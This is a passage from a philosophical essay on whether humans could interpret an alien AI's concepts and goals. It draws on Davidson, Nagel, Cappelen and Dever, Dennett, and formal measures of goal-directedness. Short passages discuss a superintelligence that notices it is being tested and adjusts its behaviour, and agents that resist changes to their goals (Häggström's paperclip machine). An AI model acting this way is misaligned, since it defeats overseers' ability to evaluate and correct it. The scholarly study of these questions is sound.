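Collaboration also has a limit, because a group can share the work of understanding something only if the work divides into parts that its members, with their tools, can handle. McGinn later conjectured that humans understand the world by breaking it down into simple elements and laws for combining them, and that some things can't be understood that way. If he is right, more people wouldn't help with those things. Boudry and colleagues call the conjecture speculative, and McGinn's examples, such as consciousness and free will, are all disputed.

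Wolpert expects more capable minds, biological or artificial, to arrive within 50 to 100 years, and suggests asking them whether there are concepts no human could grasp. People could presumably understand the answer "yes" even if nobody could explain the concepts to them.

### If some concepts are out of reach

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes sense. Even if an AI did think with concepts no human could grasp, "goal", "cause" and "scarce resource" could still apply to it. Closure concerns concepts that people lack, and they already have these. A rat can't follow the arithmetic in a household's budget, but it can correctly learn to expect crumbs after the household eats dinner.

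A rat that eats poisoned grain is right that grain is usually food, but it can't grasp that somebody put this grain there to kill it. If humans were unable to grasp some of a machine's concepts, their description of the machine could also be true but leave out what mattered most.

Their description could also be false. People might naturally explain a machine by its goals, as they once explained sunrise by the sun's motion, while the true explanation is beyond them. But closure alone gives no reason to think this has happened. A defender of the inconceivability argument would need more specific evidence, such as a series of failed predictions based on the machine's supposed goals.

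People may be able to reason about causes even if one concept of causation is beyond them. On McGinn's reading, Hume argued that the human mind can't grasp objective causal necessity, a connection in the world that forces one event to follow another. Even if Hume was right, people can discover that a room gets darker when they close the shutters, and they can ask whether a machine keeps track of facts like that.

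Miners in central Europe spent centuries throwing away pitchblende, a black ore that got in the way of the silver. It contains uranium, but they had no concept of nuclear energy and couldn't have guessed that anyone would ever want it. They understood that some rocks are valuable but misjudged which ones. People could make the same mistake about which resources a machine with a better grasp of physics would use.

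## Whether something could be a mind and defy interpretation

People who lack some of a machine's concepts may still work out much of what it thinks. The inconceivability argument would be stronger if there could be a mind whose thoughts people couldn't interpret at all. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of the idea of such a mind. In his view, people can interpret a creature only by finding that it shares most of their beliefs, and unless they can interpret it, they have no good reason to say that it speaks.

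### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson was attacking the view that different peoples or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts, called conceptual schemes. He noticed that its supporters tend to illustrate it with examples that count against it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, maintained that the Hopi language contains a picture of reality so different from the English one that the two languages can't "be calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

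Davidson's argument begins by linking conceptual schemes to languages. If someone can translate one language into another, the speakers of both can share a scheme. A wholly alien scheme would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours.

Davidson next considers how anyone could tell that something they couldn't translate was a language. Visitors from space might make long runs of clicks, but the clicks would be speech only if the visitors had beliefs and intended to express them. An observer might guess from the way a visitor moves that it believes there is a wall ahead. But nobody could guess from its movements that it believes, in Davidson's example, that perseverance keeps honour bright. He thinks an observer probably couldn't attribute such a complex belief to a speaker without translating the speaker's words. An observer who can't translate any of the clicks therefore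 has little reason to call them speech.

A go-between wouldn't help much. Suppose people can translate Saturnian but can't understand Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells them that it can translate Plutonian. They would have to wonder whether they had correctly translated what the Saturnian said about translating.

So far, this shows only what people could have evidence for. Davidson accepts that he can't just decree that whatever people can't translate isn't a language, so he looks for another test that an untranslatable language might pass. Defenders of alien schemes usually suggest that a scheme organises the world or that it fits experience. Organising a wardrobe means arranging the clothes in it, and a language likewise organises the world by sorting the things in it. Anyone who can say which things it sorts has begun to translate it. Davidson thinks a theory that fits all possible experience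 is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme that passed this second test would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

He argues that nobody understands truth well enough, independently of translation, to make sense of that description. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth for a language. For every sentence in the language, the theory must yield a statement such as "The German sentence 'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of that statement translates the German sentence, so nobody can complete such a statement for a sentence that nobody can translate.

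This is probably the weakest step. Tarski's test tells people how to check a theory of truth for a language they can already translate, and it doesn't follow that sentences in other languages can't be true. Scholars have never deciphered Linear A, a script used on Crete more than 3,400 years ago, but they are confident that it records a language and that many of the surviving tablets are accounts, some of them presumably accurate. Davidson could reply that scholars think so only because they understand part of what they see. They can read the numerals, and they have noticed that one word keeps appearing next to the total. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that people have to understand part of a language to recognise it as one, and a language could exist even if nobody could understand any of it.

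### The principle of charity

Davidson also argues that nobody could find out that another speaker's beliefs or concepts were radically different from their own. This argument depends on how interpretation works. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view watches a ketch go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," the friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But it is more likely that they use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

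What people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean. Someone interpreting an unknown language knows neither at the start. According to Davidson, the only way to begin is to assume that the speakers are mostly right about the world, and to see what their words would then have to mean. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If the speakers say a word almost only when it rains, the interpreter supposes that the word is about rain. An interpreter who assumed that they were always wrong about the weather could take the word to mean snow, fog or anything else.

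The principle isn't about kindness, and it allows for mistakes. If the speakers say their word for rain while someone is hosing down the roof, the interpreter can conclude that the noise fooled them. But an interpreter can identify such a mistake only against a background of the speakers' true beliefs. The more errors an interpreter attributes to the speakers, the more likely the interpreter has misunderstood them. Davidson therefore thinks that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different beliefs or concepts. He doesn't conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same either.

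If Davidson is right, it would be hard to maintain that a machine talks to people but that the concept of a goal doesn't apply to it. On his account, speaking requires intentions, and an intention to tell someone something is already a modest goal.

His account also gives a reason to be cautious if researchers interpret a machine charitably and report that it believes mostly what people believe, since their method partly guaranteed that result. The guarantee is only partial because charitable interpretation can fail. For example, someone who tried to treat the patter of rain on a roof as speech would find no reasonably simple way to interpret it as mostly true.

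### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, accused Davidson of idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds. He took Davidson's view to imply that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive. Nagel wrote that this claim "seems crazily self-important", given how small a part of the universe people are.

Nagel's counterexample is a group of people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can talk and reason, but they will never grasp some truths, such as those in advanced physics. If nobody else had ever existed, one of them might still wonder whether there were truths that none of them could understand, and the answer would be yes. A friend who objected that the idea of such a truth made no sense would be wrong. Nagel thinks ordinary adults might be limited in the same way compared with some other kind of being.

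In 2013 a visitor to the AskPhilosophers website objected to a similar remark of Nagel's, that nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The visitor wrote that nine-year-olds are clever and perhaps lack only time and information, so someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain but went on learning for decades might come to understand the equations. Maitzen (2013), a philosopher who answered the question, thought, much as Fodor had, that a finite brain probably has a finite capacity for understanding. Even if the visitor was right about nine-year-olds, Nagel could instead point out that some adults with learning disabilities speak fluently about their families and their work but can't learn algebra, however patiently somebody teaches them.

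In Nagel's example, translation fails only partly. His permanent nine-year-olds would understand a physicist who asked for the milk or complained about a late train. In the laboratory, they could see that the physicist was trying to make a needle move, and that turning a dial made it move. They would not understand the physicist's explanation of why. Words for wanting and causing things would be among the easiest for them to translate.

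The failure is also one-sided, since the physicist can understand everything the nine-year-olds say. Davidson mentions in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries" of this kind. So Nagel's example doesn't undermine the argument against a wholly untranslatable language. At most, it refutes Davidson's further claim that people can't make sense of truths they couldn't state in their own language.

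Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, argues that it may not refute even that. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and is watching a game in which one player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow anything so complicated. Yet the child knows every word in the explanation. Similarly, a superior being's knowledge might all be translatable into English, but into sentences that no human could understand. Davidson could then accept that some facts are beyond human understanding and still hold that people could state every truth in their own language.

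This makes Davidson's position consistent. But if a translation can be perfectly accurate and still make no sense to anyone who reads it, then being able to translate every language doesn't guarantee that people can understand every mind. Edward's example may also not cover all of Nagel's cases. The child watching the chess game has all the concepts but loses track of how they fit together, whereas a nine-year-old seems to lack the concept of a magnetic field. Perhaps a physicist could define a field in words the nine-year-old knows, but it isn't obvious that every concept can be built up from simpler ones in this way.

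Edward also disputes the charge of idealism. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, he points out that someone can think everything in the world is the sort of thing people could conceive of and still accept that mountains and foxes would go on existing if every mind disappeared.

### The lion

Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a talking lion seems to conflict with Davidson's view. Davidson would see no reason to call the lion's noises speech if nobody could understand any of them.

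A talking lion would probably be fairly easy to interpret, because lions see the same herds that people see, get hungry and tired, and defend their young. If it made one sound when wildebeest came to the waterhole and another when a strange male approached its cubs, an interpreter could begin to work out what each sound meant. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, say they are "reasonably optimistic" about understanding a talking lion, since lions resemble people in many of the ways that matter.

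Wittgenstein may have meant something that Davidson could accept. Shortly before he mentions the lion, Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who has mastered the language but still doesn't understand the people. Someone might similarly translate every sentence a lion uttered and remain baffled by what it cared about. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs already there. Zoologists can explain that the mothers are then ready to breed again sooner, but knowing this wouldn't make it much easier to feel at home in a conversation with him.

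### The ocean in *Solaris*

Lem's ocean is much harder to interpret than a lion. Cappelen and Dever observe that it doesn't obviously have anything like human goals or mental states that track the world. It has no young to defend and no visible rivals, and it never does anything that is clearly a statement, so an interpreter has no sentences to assume are mostly true.

The scientists in the novel have some evidence that the ocean thinks. The planet circles two suns and should follow an unstable path, but the ocean somehow keeps its orbit steady. This is one of their best reasons for suspecting a mind, and the nearest they come to identifying an aim, since it looks like something the ocean might be trying to do. If they decided that it was only a physical process, like a river wearing its channel smooth, they would have less reason to believe in either the aim or the mind.

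Near the end of the novel, the narrator holds out a gloved hand to a wave. The wave flows around the glove, leaving a thin layer of air between them. After he repeats this several times, the wave stops responding. Its behaviour fits both a simple reflex that wears off with repetition and the curiosity followed by boredom that readers naturally see in it. Nothing else in the scene favours either explanation.

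Davidson's paper gives good reason to deny that the ocean is talking, but it is less clear that the paper gives any reason to deny that the ocean is thinking. Davidson later argued, in 1982, that a creature can't reason or weigh evidence without language, which would rule out a silent thinker. Many people find that hard to believe of apes or crows. If they are right, Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a mind like the ocean's. Lem could simply write that the ocean thought, but scientists who met a real ocean like this would need evidence, and the best evidence would be signs that it noticed things and acted on them.

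### Minds that split and merge

Shanahan describes minds that would be stranger than a lion but easier to understand than the ocean. He adapts them from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined an intelligent creature that often divides, as an amoeba does, and merges with others. Each new creature inherits all the psychological characteristics of the one that divided, or as much as possible from each of those that merged. Shanahan doubts that such creatures could think very well, because splitting and merging would keep interrupting them, so he gives them stable periods long enough to complete a train of thought. He suggests that this way of life would be easier for AI systems than for animals, because memory is easier to copy, divide and join in a computer.

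If two of these creatures merged at noon and the result split into three at dusk, each of the three would remember two different mornings and gain little by asking which was really its own. The idea of a lasting self, with one past and one future, would mostly drop out of their thinking. So would worry about personal survival, since there would be no clear fact about who had survived. Shanahan allows that a creature might still think about itself during a stable period, and he doesn't claim that such minds couldn't tell themselves apart from other things. But they would more naturally conclude that "there is thought", a phrase he takes from Bertrand Russell, than follow Descartes in concluding "I think, therefore I am".

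Shanahan's creatures still distinguish between how things seem and how they are. He follows Davidson's 1982 paper in treating an understanding of this difference as necessary for human-level thought. A creature without this understanding couldn't suspect that it was mistaken, so it would have no reason to test anything. Because Shanahan's creatures have it, they can form hypotheses, run experiments, investigate the world together, and even wonder whether all their experience is an illusion.

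An interpreter could make good progress with minds like these, because the minds would be right about most of what they had investigated and their instruments would give the same readings as ours. People can also describe what these minds lack. For example, we could truthfully say that one creature ceased to exist at noon, even if nothing in its way of thinking gave it a reason to care.

Shanahan concludes from this picture that there is no reason to expect such an AI to want to reproduce or improve itself. This may not follow. A mind with no fear of death could still need to keep going long enough to finish an experiment, and better instruments or a better memory might help it finish. Shanahan expects any sophisticated intelligence to have a certain "unity of purpose", so the AI he describes would still have purposes even without a self.

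His example shows that people can make sense of a very strange mind, but not that they could make sense of every mind, because he chose features that would make this one intelligible. He admits that people may lack the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever, philosophers of language, think Davidson is too confident about translation, but they don't conclude that people would be helpless without it. Their subject is *content*, meaning what a sentence or an internal state represents. They ask whether an AI system's states could represent things that no human sentence does.

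In their main example, people in a community have started to die younger. Nobody can work out why, so researchers give an AI system an enormous amount of data, including medical records, weather reports and crime figures. The system identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a parasite, but it might also be something that cuts across categories such as disease and weather, and that people have no words to describe.

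Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why Davidson's method might not produce a translation. People could recognise that the system was classifying things intelligently but find that none of their own categories matched its classes. Or the method might be unable to start, because it requires a speaker that has beliefs and desires, or at least acts rationally. Cappelen and Dever suspect that AI systems have nothing like desires, and only something loosely comparable to beliefs. The first reason is less damaging to Davidson, who accepts that translation can fail in places if it works well enough elsewhere for people to see where it fails. In the example, researchers know that the system is classifying patients and birds, and which ones it has picked out. The second reason is more serious, because the system would lack the beliefs and desires that charity is supposed to interpret.

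An AI system's use of English doesn't settle what its words mean. Davidson makes a related point about people by imagining a government minister who orders them to stop talking about emotions and talk only about physiology. They might obey but use the new words to mean what the old ones did, so the words people use don't show which concepts they have. Cappelen and Dever apply the same thought to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white", if it means anything, might depend partly on how an archive of web pages extracted and stored the training text. They offer this only as a possibility, and it seems rather unlikely. If a model produces "it is snowing" in the right circumstances and draws the usual conclusions from it, an interpreter has good reason to think the words have their usual meaning.

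### Approaching a content through its role

A system's contents may be alien, and so may whatever gives it those contents. An example from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) shows why something has to give a system its contents. A bank's AI system gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. The system is a long series of calculations, and the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films if it had been trained on different data. So the calculations alone don't make 550 a measure of whether Lucie is likely to repay a loan. Something else has to, such as the millions of old credit cases on which programmers trained the system.

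In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever allow that something quite unfamiliar might give an AI's states their contents, but they don't think just anything could. They imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and that it says so by having quartz crystals in its upper left corner. If this person can defend this claim just by replying that rocks have their own way of meaning things, then anything can mean anything.

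The argument for ruling out the rock depends on what contents do, and it uses recessions as an analogy. A society without banks or money could have a recession, because its people might barter less and its economy might shrink. But a recession couldn't consist of everyone needing a haircut, since that has nothing to do with economic growth. One role of contents in human life is to let people judge whether someone's actions and changes of mind are reasonable, given what that person believes, and the crystals in a rock play no similar role.

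Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that helps to guide the world economy, and whose states represent probabilities over sets of strategies for playing certain games. The states get these contents from the simulated games the system plays and from how stock markets react to its outputs. Although the system doesn't act or change its mind as a person does, people can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it organises itself to spot opportunities. If these contents make the best sense of its successes and failures, that is a reason to attribute them to it.

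People could then look for something of their own that did a similar job, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing it, so "I am in pain" doesn't mean quite the same thing, but a listener who took one for the other would usually know what to do next. Cappelen and Dever also consider learning the alien concept outright. Someone could invent the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the AI's red light flash, but they would still understand almost nothing about it, just as a person can name a Greek sentence without knowing what it means. To use the word as the AI uses the concept, they would have to learn from the AI in the right way, and nobody knows what that way would be.

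They apply this to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. An AI with no concept of injury couldn't follow the rule as written. Its designers might look for one of the AI's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing and does a similar job. But that concept could easily match injury in every case the designers checked and differ from it in one they hadn't thought of.

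Cappelen and Dever think that the method may eventually stop working. It relies on contents playing similar roles in humans and machines, and their role in human life depends on the fact that people perceive things, keep track of particular objects, exchange information and act on evidence. Some AI systems might have nothing comparable to action or to the handling of evidence. In that case, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking the more abstract question of what action and rational assessment are for, in the hope of finding something in the AI that serves a similar purpose. If that failed, people could try a still more abstract question, and there is no fixed limit to how often they might have to do this. Cappelen and Dever accept that people might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to a sufficiently different AI.

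That conclusion wouldn't support the inconceivability argument, which requires a mind whose thoughts are hidden from us. If the concept of content didn't apply to a machine, the machine wouldn't represent anything, so it would have no thoughts to be hidden. It might still be dangerous, and people would have to study it as they study floods.

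## Whether an intelligence must have goals

Loggerhead turtles hatch on beaches at night and crawl to the sea. A hatchling probably has no concept of the sea. It crawls toward the lowest and brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach lies over the water. Someone who assumes that it is trying to reach the sea will predict its path very well, unless there is a brightly lit hotel behind the dunes, in which case the hatchling may crawl inland toward the lights.

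People use the word "goal" in two senses. A goal can be an inner representation, a state of a system that stands for some outcome and helps to determine what the system does. An architect who draws a house before building it has a goal in this sense. A goal can also be a pattern in behaviour, in which a system tends to bring about the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles. A sea turtle hatchling on a dark beach has a behavioural goal of reaching the sea, although it probably doesn't represent the sea.

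Whether every intelligence has goals depends partly on how one defines intelligence. For the inconceivability argument, it matters more whether people could tell if a very alien intelligence had goals. They might fail if they had to read its inner representations, but they have a better chance if they can look for a pattern in its behavior.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which means predicting behavior from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The intentional stance works poorly for a thrown stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's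 laws predict directly. The intentional stance works much better for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A full mechanical description of its neural network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who are so good at physics that they never need the intentional stance. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have used a different telephone or different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. Dennett thought that Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a real pattern in the world, even if all their predictions were right.

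He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They listen to a woman on the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and it can't understand how the human did so well with so little information.

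Unlike Dennett's Martians, people who met a superintelligence couldn't calculate its behaviour from physics, so they would need the intentional stance more than the Martians do. But the Martian story also supports a version of the worry behind the inconceivability argument. The Martians overlook a pattern because they don't use the concept that would reveal it, and people might overlook patterns in a machine's behaviour for the same reason. Their description would then be incomplete, but it could still be accurate about the patterns it covered.

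### Inferring a goal from behaviour

How much behaviour would someone need to see? Suppose a system moving through a network of passages comes to ten junctions with four exits each, and every time it takes the exit that leads toward the same one of 100 possible targets. If it chose exits at random, the probability of this would be (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or slightly less than one in a million. If it were heading for that target and took the right exit 90 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

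The observers might have started out very doubtful that the system was seeking anything, and put the odds at 1 to 1,000. They also didn't know which target it would turn out to be, so they divided those odds equally among all 100. After the ten junctions, the odds that it is heading for this target become

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{0.9^{10}}{(1/4)^{10}}\approx 3.7$$

or nearly 4 to 1 in favour. If it gets the next ten junctions right as well, the odds rise to about 1.3 million to 1.

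The observers assumed nothing about the system's inner concepts. It might represent the target much as a person would, through a concept no human could learn, or not at all. But the observers needed a concept of the target themselves, and the target had to be on their list. If the system had been heading for something not on the list, its route might have looked aimless. So people could miss an alien machine's goal, but they could also find strong evidence for one without understanding how the machine thinks.

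This calculation compares goal-seeking only with chance. The path of a marble rolling through a tilted maze isn't random either, and the marble might pass the same ten junctions on its way to the lowest corner.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues deal with the marble by comparing two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a system that they describe by a rule linking what it receives to what it does next. An *agent* is one that they describe by the outcome it is trying to achieve. They begin with even odds and then apply the standard rule for updating probabilities:

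$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the behaviour, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the average for the device descriptions.

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first treated it as a device that chose each move according to what was in front of it and which way it had just gone, and the second as an agent that headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was far more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds for an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, because simple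 reactions were unlikely to reach a balloon that was so hard to get to. A system's behaviour can therefore be strong evidence that it has a goal even if it pursues the goal rather badly.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as an engineer could, but it isn't trying to. They propose instead that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not behave differently if the pipe were too wide for it to block.

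The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. A mouse that wants the cheese should go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it should switch to going left. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose.

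An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program stops adapting once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different program. If they are right, people could learn something about an alien machine's goals by studying how its makers produced it.

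The test is also harder to use on a superintelligence than on a mouse. It requires the system to notice the change, and a capable machine might realise it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Goals probably come in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea as how much better someone can predict a system by supposing it is pursuing a particular outcome than by guessing at random.

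They begin with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score according to how desirable it is. An agent pursuing *U* might be good or bad at it, so they construct a model of behaviour for every level of success. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving its level, which avoids building in any other assumptions. They then pick the model that best predicts what the system actually does, *π*. The result is its maximum-entropy goal-directedness:

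$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum covers every decision *D*. The first logarithm measures the probability that the model *π′* gives to that decision, based on the information Pa<sub>*D*</sub> available to the system at the time. The second measures the probability of picking that decision at random from the |dom(*D*)| options. The symbol 𝔼<sub>*π*</sub> means the average over what the system actually does.

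For example, suppose a mouse must turn left or right to reach some cheese, and it turns toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also turns toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always turned toward the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that turned at random would score 0. A system that always took the correct exit at ten four-way junctions would score about 13.9.

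A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. To find out whether the mouse liked cheese, someone would have to check which way it ran.

Another difficulty is that a system can score badly because it is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

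$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Suppose a system has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give a 15-centimetre tower, and the system is able to build one of 18 centimetres. If it builds one of 17 centimetres, it has gained two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is two thirds.

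Everitt and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to language models available in early 2025. The models could measure the blocks only imprecisely, so a careful builder would measure each one several times. When a model's only job was to estimate the height of one block, it took plenty of measurements. When measuring was the first step in building a tower, it took fewer and often chose the wrong blocks. Most of the models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, and telling them to try harder helped only a little. They had been given a goal in plain English and could have pursued it better than they did.

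### Whether everything has a goal

Anyone can invent a utility function that fits any behaviour. For example, a fly buzzing around a kitchen perfectly maximises a function that awards one point for every turn the fly actually makes. Some critics conclude that it is meaningless to say a system has a goal.

The junction example shows what is wrong with this conclusion. There are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible routes through ten junctions. If the observers had allowed a separate goal for every route, including those that lead nowhere in particular, they would have had to divide their initial odds among more than a million goals instead of 100. If a goal-seeker that makes a mistake is equally likely to take any of the three wrong exits, goal-seeking in general would then give the observed route exactly the same probability as chance does, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 however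 many junctions the system passed. Observers can therefore learn a lot from behaviour if they start with a limited list of goals, but nothing if they count anything as a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues exclude a system's own actions from the list of possible goals. For instance, they ask whether a mouse is directed toward cheese, but don't count "making exactly these movements" as a goal. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

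But someone has to decide which possible goals go on the list. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness therefore can't be an objective property. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or just an end to its hunger. No measurement can settle which until someone has specified the possible goals very precisely. With two mice, each of which may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a high score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

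An experimenter can settle some of these questions by replacing the cheese with a nut. But some distinctions will always remain untested, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement doesn't identify one true goal. This matters for safety because two goals that predict the same behaviour in a laboratory, such as reaching the sea and crawling toward the light, may predict very different behaviour outside it.

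However, their view doesn't support the inconceivability argument. That argument depends on there being a fact about whether an alien mind has goals that people can never discover. If a goal is only a description that fits a system well or badly from an observer's point of view, there is no such hidden fact. People would just have to find out whether the description fits.

### Money pumps

Some writers have tried to show in advance that a very intelligent system would have goals. A person might prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and be willing to pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they prefer. If they start with a cherry, a trader can swap it for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for the original cherry, charging a penny each time. The person is then three pennies poorer with the same cherry, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which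 economists call a money pump.

According to coherence arguments, an intelligent agent would notice that its circular preferences were making it lose out, and would correct them. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, including not being circular, acts as though it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Many people have taken this to mean that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue a goal.

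The money-pump argument assumes an agent that already has preferences, including a preference not to lose money. It doesn't apply to a weather model, which owns nothing and has no preferences about trades. So coherence arguments may help explain how an agent's preferences will develop, but they can't show that every intelligence has preferences. They also don't determine what the utility function would be about. A system with perfectly consistent preferences might care only about the next ten seconds, or about following a rule.

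Katja Grace of AI Impacts adds that a system trying to become coherent might not succeed. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices its confusion about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a loop. Grace suspects that most such changes would do more good than this one, but she points out that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, or whether it would turn a given system into a maximiser quickly, slowly or not at all.

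Grace also describes systems that would be useful without being anything like maximisers. Designers could give a household robot a vast number of "if this, then that" rules, chosen so that the house usually ended up tidy. Under ordinary conditions, the robot would have a behavioural goal of tidiness. But it wouldn't look for new ways to make the house tidier, or try to stop untidy people from visiting, because its rules wouldn't include those actions. Strictly speaking, Grace says, nothing physical can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be too long. Humans fall well short of it and can still do a great deal of damage.

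### When a goal stops making sense

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. If someone in 1750 had built an intelligent machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible, and the machine had then worked out modern chemistry, it would have learned that phlogiston does not exist. It is unclear what the machine would have done next.

Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that model with a better one. De Blanc suggested matching the situations in the old model with those in the new one so that the agent's actions have results as similar as possible in both. The agent could then carry its old scores over to the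 new model.

In the phlogiston example, the best match might be fuel, in which case the machine would go on collecting charcoal. But chemists also believed that metals contained phlogiston and lost it when they rusted, so the machine might start polishing iron instead. An observer who had watched it collect charcoal for years would have good evidence of a goal, but could still be wrong about what the machine would do after learning that phlogiston does not exist.

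This makes it hard to predict a machine that is much better at science than people are, though the difficulty is more limited than the one the inconceivability argument describes. The machine has a behavioural goal before the crisis and may well have one afterwards, and people could identify each goal by watching the machine for long enough. But they can't safely assume that the goal will stay the same while the machine's concepts change.

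If the semiotic argument against the orthogonality thesis is right, such changes are much more common, because any new knowledge an agent can use in its plans alters what its goal means. The cheese-seeking program has no concept of anything outside its maze. A superintelligent version would understand that the cheese was part of a software program and might plan to get people to rebuild the old maze.

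An outside observer, though, would still see both programs trying to get the yellow cheese. In an online discussion, a reader asked the argument's author in what direction greater intelligence would push an agent's goals. The author couldn't name one, and said only that agents with similar intelligence and surroundings would tend to have similar goals. Even if that is true, it gives little idea of what those goals would be.

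There is also reason to think that agents would resist having their goals changed. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that makes paperclips and starts to wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find, but offers to preserve a mountain of them if the first machine changes its goal.

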